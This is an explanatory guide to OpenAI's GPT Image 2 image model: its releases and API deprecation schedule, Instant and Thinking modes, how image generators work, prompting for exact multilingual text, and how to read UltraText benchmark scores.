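# ChatGPT Images 2.0 and GPT Image 2: using the model and judging its results

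## What OpenAI released in April 2026 and what followed

ChatGPT Images 2.0 is an image generator and editor that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 21 April 2026. Users type a description of the image they want, or upload pictures and describe a change. The model that produces the images is called GPT Image 2. Developers can also use it outside ChatGPT by sending requests from their own programs through OpenAI's API, where the model is named gpt-image-2.

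OpenAI has released two newer image models since GPT Image 2, Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 and Images 2.6 on 4 November, and it plans to close gpt-image-2 to API requests on 10 February 2027. That date matters more to people about to build on the model than to people judging images already in circulation, because pictures made with GPT Image 2 will stay online long after the model is gone.

### The launch

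OpenAI announced the product in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) and began the rollout the same day in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding assistant. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0; Available to all ChatGPT and Codex users* (2026) said it was available to everyone on both services, which was roughly right for the basic version. Index.vn's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode* reported that free accounts got the base model, while paid Plus and Pro subscribers got Thinking mode, in which a reasoning model plans the image and can search the web. Enterprise and Edu customers had to wait, and a reply under the launch post on OpenAI's developer forum said the enterprise tier was coming "soon".

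That forum post, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2* (2026), announced API access for developers on the same day. It also explained why image generation is useful in a coding assistant, since programmers can ask Codex for visual assets based on what they are already building there. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) described this as a shift, with OpenAI now competing on workflow with the design tools Canva and Figma as well as on quality with other image generators.

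Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) described accurate charts and scientific diagrams as part of OpenAI's bid to appeal to professionals, and most of the advertised improvements fit that aim. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reported OpenAI's claims that the model follows instructions more closely, places objects more reliably and keeps complex layouts of text, symbols and interface elements coherent. OpenAI emphasized Japanese, Korean and Chinese, promising text that is correct and fits naturally into the picture. ForkLog's *OpenAI Unveils 'Thinking' Image Generator* (2026) listed dense text as another claimed improvement.

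The new formats range from a banner three times as wide as it is tall (3:1) to an upright strip of the same proportions (1:3). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026) suggested infographics as an obvious use and gave the maximum width as 2,000 pixels, while OpenAI said "up to 2K". With Thinking mode on, a single prompt can produce up to eight related images, enough for a short comic or a set of matching advertisements.

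Anyone with an account can check the shapes, sizes and number of images. The claims about reliability are harder to check, because "more reliable instruction-following" is a comparison with earlier models and OpenAI's post for developers gave no error rate.

### The models that came before

The line that led to GPT Image 2 began on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI released 4o image generation, named after GPT-4o, the language model it was part of. OpenAI's previous image models were called DALL·E. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described the new system as significantly more capable than the DALL·E 3 series and said it could produce photorealistic images, transform an uploaded picture, and reliably include text in an image. The programmer Simon Willison's blog post *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) said the release brought ChatGPT 100 million new users in a week.

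Developers got access to the technology a month later. OpenAI's *Changelog* of API releases lists gpt-image-1 on 23 April 2025 and a cheaper version, gpt-image-1-mini, on 6 October.

By then Google had caught up. It had released its Nano Banana image model in August 2025, and its Gemini assistant grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025). Nano Banana Pro followed on 20 November and went viral for diagrams that made sense and for clean text inside images, long a weak spot of image generators. Willison said Google had "eclipsed" OpenAI's feature.

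OpenAI responded with GPT Image 1.5 on 16 December 2025. *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (OpenAI, 2025) emphasises editing. The model was supposed to change only what the user asked for and leave lighting, composition and people's appearance alone. It was also up to four times faster and handled smaller and denser text, and image inputs and outputs cost 20% less than with gpt-image-1. To show that it followed instructions, OpenAI asked old and new models for a six-by-six grid of named things, including a subway token, a Canada goose and the word "miracle". The company conceded that results "remain imperfect" and said it still had to work on finer edits and more detailed output "across languages". Four months later, text in more languages was one of the main selling points of Images 2.0.

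### Images 2.5, Images 2.6 and the closing of older models

OpenAI added a preview of transparent backgrounds to GPT Image 2 in August 2026. Larger changes came with new models in September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the release brought sharper detail, edits that hold up better over a long conversation, waiting times up to 50% shorter than with Images 2.0, and a tool called Sketch that turns a user's rough drawing into a finished picture. OpenAI released it in the API as two models, Flare for speed and Sunburst for precision, at the same price per token as GPT Image 2.

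Images 2.6 added animated GIFs and was a further 50% faster, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Flare and Sunburst both moved to the new version, and Flare can return an image in as little as six seconds at the low quality setting. API users also got SVG output (drawings stored as shapes, which scale to any size without blurring) and a control for how much the model plans before it renders.

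OpenAI published total usage figures with both releases. In September, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT Images and the API models. By November, they were making 4 billion a week across ChatGPT, Codex and the API, or more than half a billion a day. That is growth of up to a third in eight weeks, but OpenAI named Codex only in the later count, so the two totals may not cover quite the same products. OpenAI did not break down either total by model. The September figure must consist mostly of images from GPT Image 2 and its predecessors, because it was published the day Images 2.5 came out, but outsiders cannot tell how the November total divides between old and new models.

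OpenAI has been retiring older image models from the API as it releases new ones. It removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 first, on 12 May 2026. The table lists the GPT Image models, with release dates from the changelog and shutdown dates from OpenAI's notices to developers.

| Model in the API | Released | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-1 | 23 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-image-1-mini | 6 October 2025 | 1 December 2026 |
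| gpt-image-1.5 and chatgpt-image-latest | 16 December 2025 | 1 December 2026 |
| gpt-image-2 | 21 April 2026 | 10 February 2027 |
| gpt-image-2.5 (Flare and Sunburst) | 8 September 2026 | none announced by 18 November 2026 |
| gpt-image-2.6 (Flare and Sunburst) | 4 November 2026 | none announced by 18 November 2026 |

OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gave developers the October shutdown date for gpt-image-1. By 18 November, the company had removed that model from its list of upcoming shutdowns, as expected once the date had passed. If the December shutdowns also happened as planned, gpt-image-2 is now the oldest image model the API accepts.

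On 10 November 2026 OpenAI declared gpt-image-2 deprecated, meaning that the model still works but will shut down on a fixed date in February, and recommended Sunburst or Flare from the 2.6 release as the replacement. The dated snapshot gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, which lets developers lock in one unchanging version of the model, shuts down on the same day, so pinning it ensures consistency only until then. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date through its sales team.

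OpenAI gave developers three months' notice of gpt-image-2's retirement, half the six months it gave for gpt-image-1.5, which it announced on 2 June. In August, OpenAI still promised on its *Deprecations* page at least six months' notice for generally available models, and three months for specialised variants such as those built for chat or coding. By November, it had added image generation models to the three-month group.

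In June OpenAI was telling users of gpt-image-1.5 to move to gpt-image-2, and those who did must now move again by February. By then gpt-image-2 will have been open to developers for under ten months, compared with eighteen for gpt-image-1. A business that builds on an OpenAI image model should probably budget for changing models every year and for testing each replacement. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching.

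OpenAI's documentation has not entirely kept up with its releases. In late November its *GPT-Image-2* page still called the model "state-of-the-art", though that had stopped being true two releases earlier. In early December OpenAI's image generation guide used the 2.5 models in its opening and code samples, and also described 2.6. A developer who copies the guide's first example will therefore not be using the model that OpenAI recommends to people leaving gpt-image-2.

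### How such a model makes a picture

Most image generators use either diffusion or autoregression, and press coverage of GPT Image 2 has touched on which one it uses.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. For training, developers take a real picture and mix in random noise, a little at first and then more, until nothing of the picture is left. In a common formulation the noisy picture at step t is

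xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original, ε is random noise, and aₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and a caption, and has to estimate ε. Training adjusts the network so that the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise shrinks. To make a new picture, the software starts with a canvas of pure noise, asks the network what noise it detects given the user's prompt, takes away part of it, and repeats, often a few dozen times. The whole canvas comes into focus together, broad composition first and fine detail last. DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 worked by diffusion.

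An autoregressive model builds a picture in sequence, much as a language model produces a sentence. An encoder first converts pictures into strings of tokens, each of which stands for a small piece of visual information. The model then learns how likely each token is, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. For a prompt c and a picture of n tokens z, the probability of the whole picture is a product:

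P(z₁, …, zₙ | c) = P(z₁ | c) × P(z₂ | z₁, c) × … × P(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁, c)

The model generates an image one token at a time, choosing each token to fit those before it, and a decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels. This can be slow, and an early token that fits badly stays in the sequence and affects everything after it. The advantage is that words and pictures can share one sequence. The model then handles the conversation so far, an uploaded photograph and the new image in the same way, and can apply what it has learned from text directly to what it depicts.

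A system can also use both methods. The decoder at the end of an autoregressive model can be a diffusion model, so evidence that a system uses one method does not rule out the other.

OpenAI described the 4o system of 2025 as autoregressive, and wrote in its addendum that image generation was "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. It has said much less about GPT Image 2. The model page lists text and images as inputs and images as outputs, but not how the model generates them. Index.vn reported that OpenAI had rebuilt the architecture "from the ground up" and called the result a "general model" or "GPT for images", but neither phrase appears in the company's launch post for developers. Even if OpenAI did use those words, they describe what it wanted to build more than how the model works. It may well be reasonable to infer from them, or from the 4o system, that GPT Image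 2 is autoregressive, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

OpenAI's per-token pricing for GPT Image 2 doesn't show that the model is autoregressive either, because a company can bill for any kind of computation by the token. The only information on training data is a general statement in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that the later models, "like OpenAI's other models", learned from diverse datasets that include public material from the internet and material from third-party partners.

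Headlines about a model that "reasons before it draws" refer to Thinking mode, in which a separate reasoning model plans the image and searches the web. This would be possible whatever method GPT Image 2 uses to turn a prompt into pixels.

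## Choosing between Instant and Thinking mode

Instant mode is a good default when the prompt already contains everything needed for the picture, as it might for a watercolour of a fox or a poster whose wording the user has already chosen. Thinking mode is worth the extra wait when ChatGPT has to look something up, work through a long document or keep one character recognisable across several pictures. In both modes, users have to check the facts in the result themselves.

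OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the release, describes Thinking mode as an addition to the image generation process, while Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* listed the two modes as separate versions of the model. In ChatGPT, Thinking mode is called "images with thinking". The word "Instant" can also mislead, because OpenAI uses it for fast chat models that write text, such as GPT-5.5 Instant.

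### From prompt to picture

In Instant mode, the user sends a prompt, with or without a picture to edit, and safety classifiers (models that sort requests into allowed and forbidden) check it. A second safety model checks the text and any uploaded pictures. GPT Image 2 then generates the image, and the same safety model checks it before the user sees it. All these checks also run in Thinking mode. They screen for breaches of OpenAI's content policy, so a harmless poster with the wrong date will pass.

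Instant mode can still fill gaps in a prompt using what the model learned in training. For example, according to SiliconANGLE, it can produce an infographic on how to cook a dish even if the user lists no ingredients.

Thinking mode starts when a subscriber selects a Thinking or Pro model in ChatGPT. It first interprets the request. OpenAI has published little about how this works, but when testers asked for forbidden pictures in its safety tests, Thinking mode often turned the request into a harmless one, and so produced fewer violating images than Instant mode. Someone with an unusual but legitimate request may therefore get a tamer picture than they asked for.

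OpenAI documents that the model can bring live search results into an image, and heise online reported that it draws on the web "as needed", so selecting Thinking mode doesn't guarantee a search. A user who needs current facts should ask for one in the prompt.

The evidence on uploaded documents comes from a demonstration at OpenAI's press conference, where Adele Li, who heads the ChatGPT Images product team, uploaded a complicated PowerPoint file on product strategy. According to Index.vn, ChatGPT extracted the main data, identified the right logo and made a poster that kept the file's style. This is useful, but OpenAI chose both the file and the occasion, and one success doesn't show how often ChatGPT leaves out a figure from the slides.

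The layout comes next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say that, given more time, the model can "plan and refine image outputs before generating them". The Next Web went further, describing a model that plans the composition and reasons about how objects relate in space before generating any pixels. This is a plausible reading of "plan", but OpenAI has not published an example of such a plan or said what form it takes.

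MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) said the model can double-check its output, and The Next Web listed output verification among the features reserved for subscribers. Both probably relied on OpenAI's launch material. But according to the release notes, the refining happens before generation, and the only check on finished images described in the system card is for policy violations. It is unclear what the model would compare the picture with, or whether it would start again after finding a mistake, so users still need to proofread the images.

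The Next Web and Index.vn attributed the reasoning to OpenAI's "O-series", the family that includes the older model o3. That label is doubtful because OpenAI was selling access to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026 and announced o3's retirement from ChatGPT in May. The system card refers only to "our reasoning stack". Google's Nano Banana Pro had already combined reasoning with image generation, according to The Decoder.

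### Who gets Thinking mode and how long it takes

Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got Thinking mode at launch, as eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reported, while free users had only Instant mode. MacRumors described web search and eight-image sets and said Images 2.0 was available to all users, without mentioning the restriction on Thinking mode. The Next Web wrongly listed Enterprise customers among those who had Thinking mode.

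OpenAI's release notes promised Thinking mode on "all paid ChatGPT plans". Go is a paid plan, but OpenAI's help page does not list it among the plans that include the mode, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* grouped it with the free tier. Anyone considering Go for Thinking mode should assume it is not included.

Access had hardly changed six months later. In late October 2026 OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT* still listed the feature for Plus, Pro and Business, with Enterprise and Edu to follow "soon". Images 2.6 came out a few days afterwards, so a company that depends on the feature may want to check the page again. But the controls have moved. On 28 April OpenAI put the thinking effort setting into ChatGPT's model picker on the web, and by October its notes described reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High, with Pro as a further option. Instructions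 written in April may therefore refer to buttons that no longer exist. ChatGPT also now uses newer image models, so a subscriber who turns on thinking today probably won't get a picture from GPT Image 2.

OpenAI has not published separate waiting times for the two modes. According to its help page, an image may take "a few minutes", depending on how complex the request is, and users can keep using ChatGPT while they wait. Thinking mode must usually be slower because it does extra work before generation begins, and a higher effort setting should make that work take longer.

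The newer models are faster, but the announced gains are easy to overstate. Suppose an image took 80 seconds with Images 2.0. OpenAI said Images 2.5 cut waiting by up to 50%, so the same image would take at least 40 seconds. It then called Images 2.6 "50% faster", which could mean 20 seconds if the image takes half the time, or about 27 if the model runs at one and a half times the speed. OpenAI did not say whether either figure includes time spent searching and planning. If the figures cover only image generation, a request that needs a lot of research will speed up much less.

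### Up to eight images from one prompt

PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) quoted OpenAI's promise that the images in a Thinking mode set would have "character and object continuity" and "sequentially build on one another". Previously, users had to prompt for each picture separately, and a character's face might change from one to the next.

The API has a setting that looks similar, a parameter called n, which sets how many images one request returns and defaults to one. A request for a girl in a red coat with n set to 4 should return four attempts at the same picture, probably with four different girls, so that the developer can choose among them. In a series, the same girl would appear in four different scenes.

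Probability notation makes the difference clearer. Let c be the prompt and x₁, x₂ and so on be whole images. If the attempts are independent, as one would expect with n, the probability of a batch is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c) × … × P(xₙ | c)

If the images in a series are generated independently, nothing keeps a girl's face consistent across them. If each image builds on the earlier ones, its probabilities depend on them, as a token's probabilities depend on earlier tokens in an autoregressive model, so the girl's face in one scene can guide the next.

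OpenAI has not explained how it produces the series. The reasoning model could simply write one careful description of the girl and put it into eight separate prompts. That would keep the coat red, but a written description leaves out most of what makes a face recognisable. OpenAI says the images build on one another, which fits a chained process better.

If that is how it works, a mistake in the first picture, such as a wrong logo on the heroine's bag, can turn up in the next seven. The first picture is therefore the most important one to check, before correcting any later ones. A 24-page picture book would need at least three runs, and the user would have to keep the character consistent between them, for example by uploading an earlier page as a reference.

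Developers can build a series themselves with OpenAI's Responses API, which supports multi-turn conversations. They request the first picture, keep it in the conversation and then request the next scene with the same character. This takes more work than a single prompt, but developers can reject a bad picture before its mistakes carry over to the next one.

### The December 2025 knowledge cutoff

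ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2025, meaning its training data contains no information about the world after that date. The Next Web concluded that the model cannot accurately depict events, people or products that emerged later unless it searches the web.

Users can also get around the cutoff by supplying the missing information. If the prompt contains the final score of a match, the match doesn't need to be in the model's training data. For an advertisement for a new phone, a photograph of the phone is more useful than a search for its name. Search is necessary when the user doesn't have the facts or wants ChatGPT to select them. It also helps with older subjects when details change, such as prices, opening hours and who holds a public office.

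The model can also be wrong about events before its cutoff. Few articles about the last weeks before December 2025 existed when the training data ended, so the model may be less accurate about those weeks than about earlier events. It can get older facts wrong too.

Free users can probably get much of the benefit of web-informed generation by asking ChatGPT for a short list of facts with links, checking them against the linked pages, and then requesting an image that uses only the corrected list. ChatGPT's ordinary chat models can search the web, and OpenAI said in May that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default for all users, had become better at deciding when to do so. This method is also useful for subscribers, because an error is easier to fix in a list than in a finished infographic.

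### An infographic on events of 2026

Suppose a software team in August 2026 wants an infographic with a timeline of how OpenAI's image models have changed since January. This is a useful example because the correct dates are known and all fall after the model's knowledge cutoff.

With a bare prompt in Instant mode, the model has no source for the timeline's entries. The last release it could have learned about is GPT Image 1.5, which came out on 16 December 2025, right at the edge of its knowledge. It could still produce a good-looking timeline with plausible names and dates, but readers couldn't tell from the design which ones it had made up. If the team typed the entries into the prompt, Instant mode would be enough, and the remaining risk would be that the model copied them incorrectly.

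In Thinking mode, ChatGPT could search for the dates, and it might find either OpenAI's own notices or news reports and old guides. Here are three entries and how a search could introduce errors into them.

| Entry on the timeline | Correct date | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 opens to developers | 21 April 2026 | Early May, which The Next Web gave at launch as the expected date |
| DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 leave the API | 12 May 2026 | No entry at all, if the search finds an older guide that treats them as available |
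| GPT Image 1.5 closes to developers | 1 December 2026 | 2 June, the day on which OpenAI announced the closure |

The first error is the date in a Next Web article that anybody could find online. The article is detailed and mostly sound, so a reasoning model could easily accept the date. More thinking would not help much if the model never opened OpenAI's changelog.

The team would have to check every date and model name against OpenAI's pages, including whether each date marks an announcement, a release or a shutdown, since these can be months apart. It should also look for omissions, because a timeline of shutdowns without gpt-image-1, which was due to shut down in October, would be wrong even if every printed word were right. The drawing needs checking too, since readers will get a false impression of the pace if the gap between April and May is as wide as the gap between June and December.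 The infographic would also soon be out of date, because OpenAI released Images 2.5 the following month.

### What happened when a reviewer tried it

Engadget's reviewer had access before the public release and tried three prompts, all about a tortoiseshell cat. The first asked for the cat in the pixel-art style of the Pokémon games for the Game Boy Advance. The reviewer chose this style because image models tend to struggle with pixel art, and because the games' distinctive look would make a rough approximation obvious. The reviewer called the result "commendable".

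The second prompt was to turn that picture into a PNG file with a transparent background. ChatGPT made the background properly transparent, which other models often fail to do, but it also changed the cat slightly. The reviewer considered this a departure from the prompt, which is reasonable because removing a background shouldn't change the cat. This request took longer than the other two, including the last, which was for a four-page manga about the cat's sunny day by a city stream.

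The length of the wait is hard to predict from the size of the job. The background removal may have involved an extra tool, since OpenAI did not add transparent backgrounds to GPT Image 2 in the API until August, but Engadget did not report what ChatGPT was doing during the wait or give any times in seconds. The review is good evidence that a subject can drift during a simple edit, but because Engadget did not report which mode handled which prompt, it cannot show whether Thinking mode makes drift more or less likely.

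None of the three prompts required research, either, so the test doesn't show how often Thinking mode prints wrong facts it found online, the error that matters most for infographics. PetaPixel reported that OpenAI expected trouble with tasks that need precise physical reasoning or exact structure, and said that highly detailed diagrams might need extra review. That warning covers many of the charts and scientific drawings that people would want Thinking mode for.

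A buyer could easily run a fair test by doing ten real jobs several times in each mode and recording the waiting time, the number of wrong facts, and any change in a character or product that should have stayed the same. Each job needs several runs because a single good or bad picture may be luck.

### What developers get instead

Thinking mode appears to be a ChatGPT feature with no equivalent switch in the API. OpenAI ties it to subscription plans and the model picker, and gives developers other controls.

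The closest substitute is again the Responses API. The developer chooses a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which can call an image model as a tool. The general-purpose model automatically rewrites the prompt before passing it on, and the API returns the new wording in a field named revised_prompt. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt makes clear that the otter is wearing the scarf. It also adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style should be heartwarming, though the user requested neither.

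Revising a prompt before generating the image can improve the prompt or add unwanted details. A developer can log the revised wording to see where an unwanted detail came from. To imitate the rest of Thinking mode, the developer's program would also have to gather facts from the web or a database before requesting the image, and inspect the image afterwards.

The 2.6 models control planning through a request field called complexity, which can be set to low, medium or high. OpenAI suggests a lower level for limited edits, such as a new background or a changed sign, and a higher one for dense text, complicated layouts and relationships between objects. Its example is a set of three paper-cut football scenes made from one prompt, and it invites developers to compare the trophy, the uniforms and the position of a sign reading "CHAMPIONS".

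The complexity setting resembles only the planning part of Thinking mode. OpenAI does not describe it as including web search, so a higher level probably won't supply news that the model missed in training. It also doesn't produce a connected series of images. The quality setting is separate and controls the rendering, so a developer can combine high complexity with low quality to try out a crowded layout as a rough draft.

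OpenAI warns that higher complexity can increase the delay and introduce unwanted changes. The setting adds planning, and a model that reconsiders the whole composition has more chances to alter something the user wanted to keep. This matters especially to people leaving gpt-image-2, because the 2.6 models use high complexity whenever a request omits the field. A program that only swaps the price on a product photo could therefore become slower and less faithful to the original than necessary. OpenAI charges no separate fee for changing the level, so it costs little to run the same edit at low and high complexity and compare everything outside the price tag.

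## Writing prompts for exact text, several languages and dense layouts

GPT Image 2 copies text from a prompt far more accurately than OpenAI's earlier image models. Someone who quotes every word and says where it goes will usually get a readable poster or slide. Small lettering and exact placement still sometimes go wrong, so names, dates and prices need checking character by character against the original. Languages other than English and Chinese need extra care, because the main tests of this model cover only those two.

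### Why image models misspelled words

Older image generators could draw a convincing café and still garble the name above its door. One wrong digit changes a price, whereas a slightly misshapen leaf is still recognizable. *UltraText Bench* (2026), which tests how well image models reproduce long texts, lists several likely reasons why lettering is hard for them.

In many image models, a text encoder, the component that turns words into numbers, splits the prompt into fragments rather than single letters, so "restaurant" might become "rest" and "aurant". The numbers for a fragment don't spell out its letters, so the model has to learn from examples which shapes belong to it. Many models also work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end, which can blur or drop thin strokes.

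Training images add to the difficulty because few have captions that give the exact wording of the signs in them. On a crowded page, the model also has to divide its capacity between the overall composition and hundreds of small shapes. UltraText did not test how much each of these problems matters, and OpenAI has published too little about GPT Image 2's design to show which of them it addressed.

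In earlier tests, image models often got text wrong. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, GPT-4o scored between 61% and 83% on TextAtlasEval, whose 4,000 samples range from text on white backgrounds to text in busy scenes. Leading models got 83% to 87% of words right on CVTG-2K, where each picture must include two to five separate pieces of English text, and all did worse as the number of pieces grew.

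UltraText Bench scores three generations of OpenAI's models from 0 to 100. The easiest English prompts contain about 490 characters of required text on average and the hardest about 2,400. For Chinese, the averages are about 395 and 745.

| Model and quality setting | Overall | English, easiest | English, hardest | Chinese, easiest | Chinese, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1, high | 37.91 | 75.81 | 37.92 | 30.49 | 9.06 |
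| GPT Image 1.5, high | 57.96 | 97.28 | 77.21 | 39.18 | 18.22 |
| GPT Image 2, low | 99.35 | 99.73 | 99.36 | 99.32 | 98.61 |

GPT Image 1.5 could already handle an English poster of a few hundred characters, so someone who makes only those may have noticed little change in April. The large gains were in long texts and especially in Chinese, even though the older models ran at the high quality setting and GPT Image 2 ran at low.

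### What OpenAI's guide recommends

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* covers the newest models. The *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, which OpenAI published in September, gives the same advice on text, and nearly all of it applies to GPT Image 2. The exceptions are the complexity field and the two highest quality settings, xhigh and max, which GPT Image 2 lacks.

The guide recommends naming the exact deliverable, such as a slide, a chart or a workflow diagram. "A slide for investors" implies large type and plenty of white space, while "an image about our market" could produce a photograph of market stalls. Prompts need no special syntax; short paragraphs, labelled sections and JSON-like lists can all work, and OpenAI suggests choosing whichever is easiest to read and update.

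Required wording goes in quotation marks. The guide suggests also spelling out an unusual name, for example "Wojciechowska" followed by W-o-j-c-i-e-c-h-o-w-s-k-a. The hyphens separate the letters, which makes sense if the model otherwise receives the name in chunks of several letters.

The prompt should also specify how often the text should appear. In OpenAI's example, an ad for a fictional streetwear brand called Thread, the prompt specifies that the tagline "Yours to Create." should appear exactly once. Without that instruction, the model might repeat the tagline on a T-shirt or a wall. The same prompt excludes extra text, watermarks and unrelated logos.

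The next details to specify are position and typography. "Centred in the top quarter, in white sans-serif capitals, with nothing behind it" leaves less room for error than "at the top". For a diagram, the guide recommends listing every label and leaving enough white space for readers to scan it quickly. Its biology example also includes an instruction to avoid tiny text, which is probably the easiest way to prevent illegible labels.

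A prompt for a chart or slide needs to include the real data. OpenAI's example prompt for a fundraising slide gives exact figures for three market sizes ($42B, $8.7B and $340M). But it also requests a bar chart of growth from 2021 to 2026 "with a subtle upward trend" and gives no values for the bars, so the model has to invent their heights. This is harmless in a demonstration with fictional figures, but in a real pitch it would put made-up data in front of investors.

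The November guide tells users to check every number on such a slide and "any extra percentage the model adds". The September version only told them to replace the sample figures with verified data. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but the model could plausibly add a growth rate nobody asked for to a slide that looks as if it should have one. Users should also do any arithmetic before writing the prompt, because image models make more errors working out an answer inside a picture than text models do on the same problem.

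OpenAI suggests comparing the medium and high quality settings for small lettering, dense information or several fonts, and it recommends high for slides with legends, axes or footnotes. GPT Image 2's results at low quality suggest that a developer can try a layout at low first and raise the setting if the small text comes out badly. Developers set the quality in the API request. In ChatGPT, a user can ask for fewer words, larger type or two images instead of one.

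Developers who use the Responses API should also check the required wording in the revised prompt, because a wrong word in the picture may have come from that prompt.

### A bilingual poster, from prompt to proofreading

Suppose a museum wants an English and Japanese poster for a late opening. The staff already have an approved translation, so the model only has to copy it. A full prompt could look like this:

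> Create a 2:3 portrait poster for the late opening of a small museum. Visitors will read it at the entrance from about two metres away.
>
> Show the museum's front door at dusk as a flat illustration in the bottom third only. Fill the rest with plain dark blue.
>
> Print each of these six lines exactly once, centred, in this order from top to bottom:
>
> 1. "Museum Late" in very large white sans-serif letters
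> 2. "夜間特別開館" in large white Japanese sans-serif characters
> 3. "Friday 12 March 2027, 18:00–21:30" in medium white letters
> 4. "2027年3月12日(金)18:00~21:30" in the same size as line 3
> 5. "Adults £8, under 18s free" in medium yellow letters
> 6. "大人8ポンド、18歳未満無料" in the same size as line 5
>
> Leave a clear gap after lines 2 and 4. Keep all text off the picture. Add no other words, numbers, logos, signs or watermarks.

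The six lines contain about 110 characters, far fewer than even the easiest UltraText prompts, but the poster can still have errors that a quick look would miss.

| Required line | What to compare | An error that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Museum Late | Both words, and that they appear once | A second copy on a sign beside the door |
| 夜間特別開館 | All six characters, stroke by stroke | 問 ("question") in place of 間, which differs only inside the frame |
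| Friday 12 March 2027, 18:00–21:30 | Every digit, and the weekday against a calendar | A closing time of 21:00 |
| 2027年3月12日(金)18:00~21:30 | Every digit against the English line, and 金 for Friday | Two languages with different closing times |
| Adults £8, under 18s free | The currency sign, the price and the age | "Under 16s" |
| 大人8ポンド、18歳未満無料 | The price, the age and 未満 ("under") | 末 in place of 未, which differs only in which horizontal stroke is longer |

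The best person to check the poster is someone who has not seen the prompt, because people who know the wording tend to read what they expect. That person types out all the text on the poster, and a text comparison tool marks each difference from the approved copy. The Japanese lines need a fluent reader. Asking ChatGPT to proofread the picture is a weaker test, since models that read images can transcribe a misspelled word with the correct spelling.

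After checking the words, the checker should look at the whole poster again to see whether the lines are in the right order, whether the gaps are in the places described in the prompt and whether any text has strayed onto the door. If one line is wrong, a request to change only that line may fix it. Somebody then has to read all six lines again, because an edit can alter nearby text.

### What a score of 99.35 means

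UltraText Bench has 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Its researchers wrote them separately for each language with help from an AI model, then reviewed them by hand. The prompts cover 24 kinds of scene, including menus, receipts, newspapers, comics and computer code, at three levels of difficulty labeled hard, very hard and extreme. Each prompt supplies the exact wording for four to twelve separate areas of the picture. The harder levels have both more text and more areas, so you can't tell from the scores which of the two causes more trouble.

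The researchers requested four pictures per prompt from GPT Image 2, or 1,728 in all. Safety filters rejected five, four of them attempts at the same comic panel, which left 1,723. A judge model, an AI model that scores the output of other models, then received each picture along with the full list of required texts and their intended positions. It gave six scores from 0 to 100: accuracy, completeness, readability, position, layout and how naturally the text fits the scene. The overall score combines them as follows:

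Overall = 0.60 × (accuracy + completeness) / 2 + 0.30 × readability + 0.05 × (position + layout) / 2 + 0.05 × scene fit

For example, the judge gave one of GPT Image 2's pictures of a bakery front 85 for accuracy, 95 for completeness, 95 for readability, 90 for position, 95 for layout and 98 for scene fit. The weighted parts are 54, 28.5, 4.6 and 4.9, which add up to about 92.

GPT Image 2 averaged 99.35, ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2 with 97.00 and Seedream 5.0 Pro with 91.45. The best model with openly available weights, Boogu-Image-0.1-Base, scored 77.89. GPT Image 2 got full marks on all six scores for 1,440 of its 1,723 pictures (83.6%). The judge gives a rating and does not count characters, so these results don't show that 83.6% of the pictures were free of errors or that the model gets 99.35% of characters right.

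The judge's ratings are sometimes plainly wrong. One picture of computer code, with 5,230 required characters, got 100 on every score although the letters in its bottom right corner were deformed and hard to read. A picture of a Chinese group chat got zero for accuracy and completeness although related text was clearly visible. A shampoo bottle without the product's name still scored 91.6 overall.

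The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the judge errs. Ten people evaluated the scores, but UltraText Bench gives no figures for how well they agreed with the judge or with one another. The judge's instructions contain no separate penalty for unrequested text, so an invented percentage on a slide might not lower the score.

The gap between GPT Image 2 and GPT Image 1.5 is too wide for occasional judging errors to explain. GPT Image 2's lead of 2.35 points over Nano Banana 2 is less certain, because the published results have no margins of error. The judge comes from a benchmark called Qwen-Image-Bench, but Qwen's two newest image models scored only about 90 and 88, which suggests the judge isn't biased towards them.

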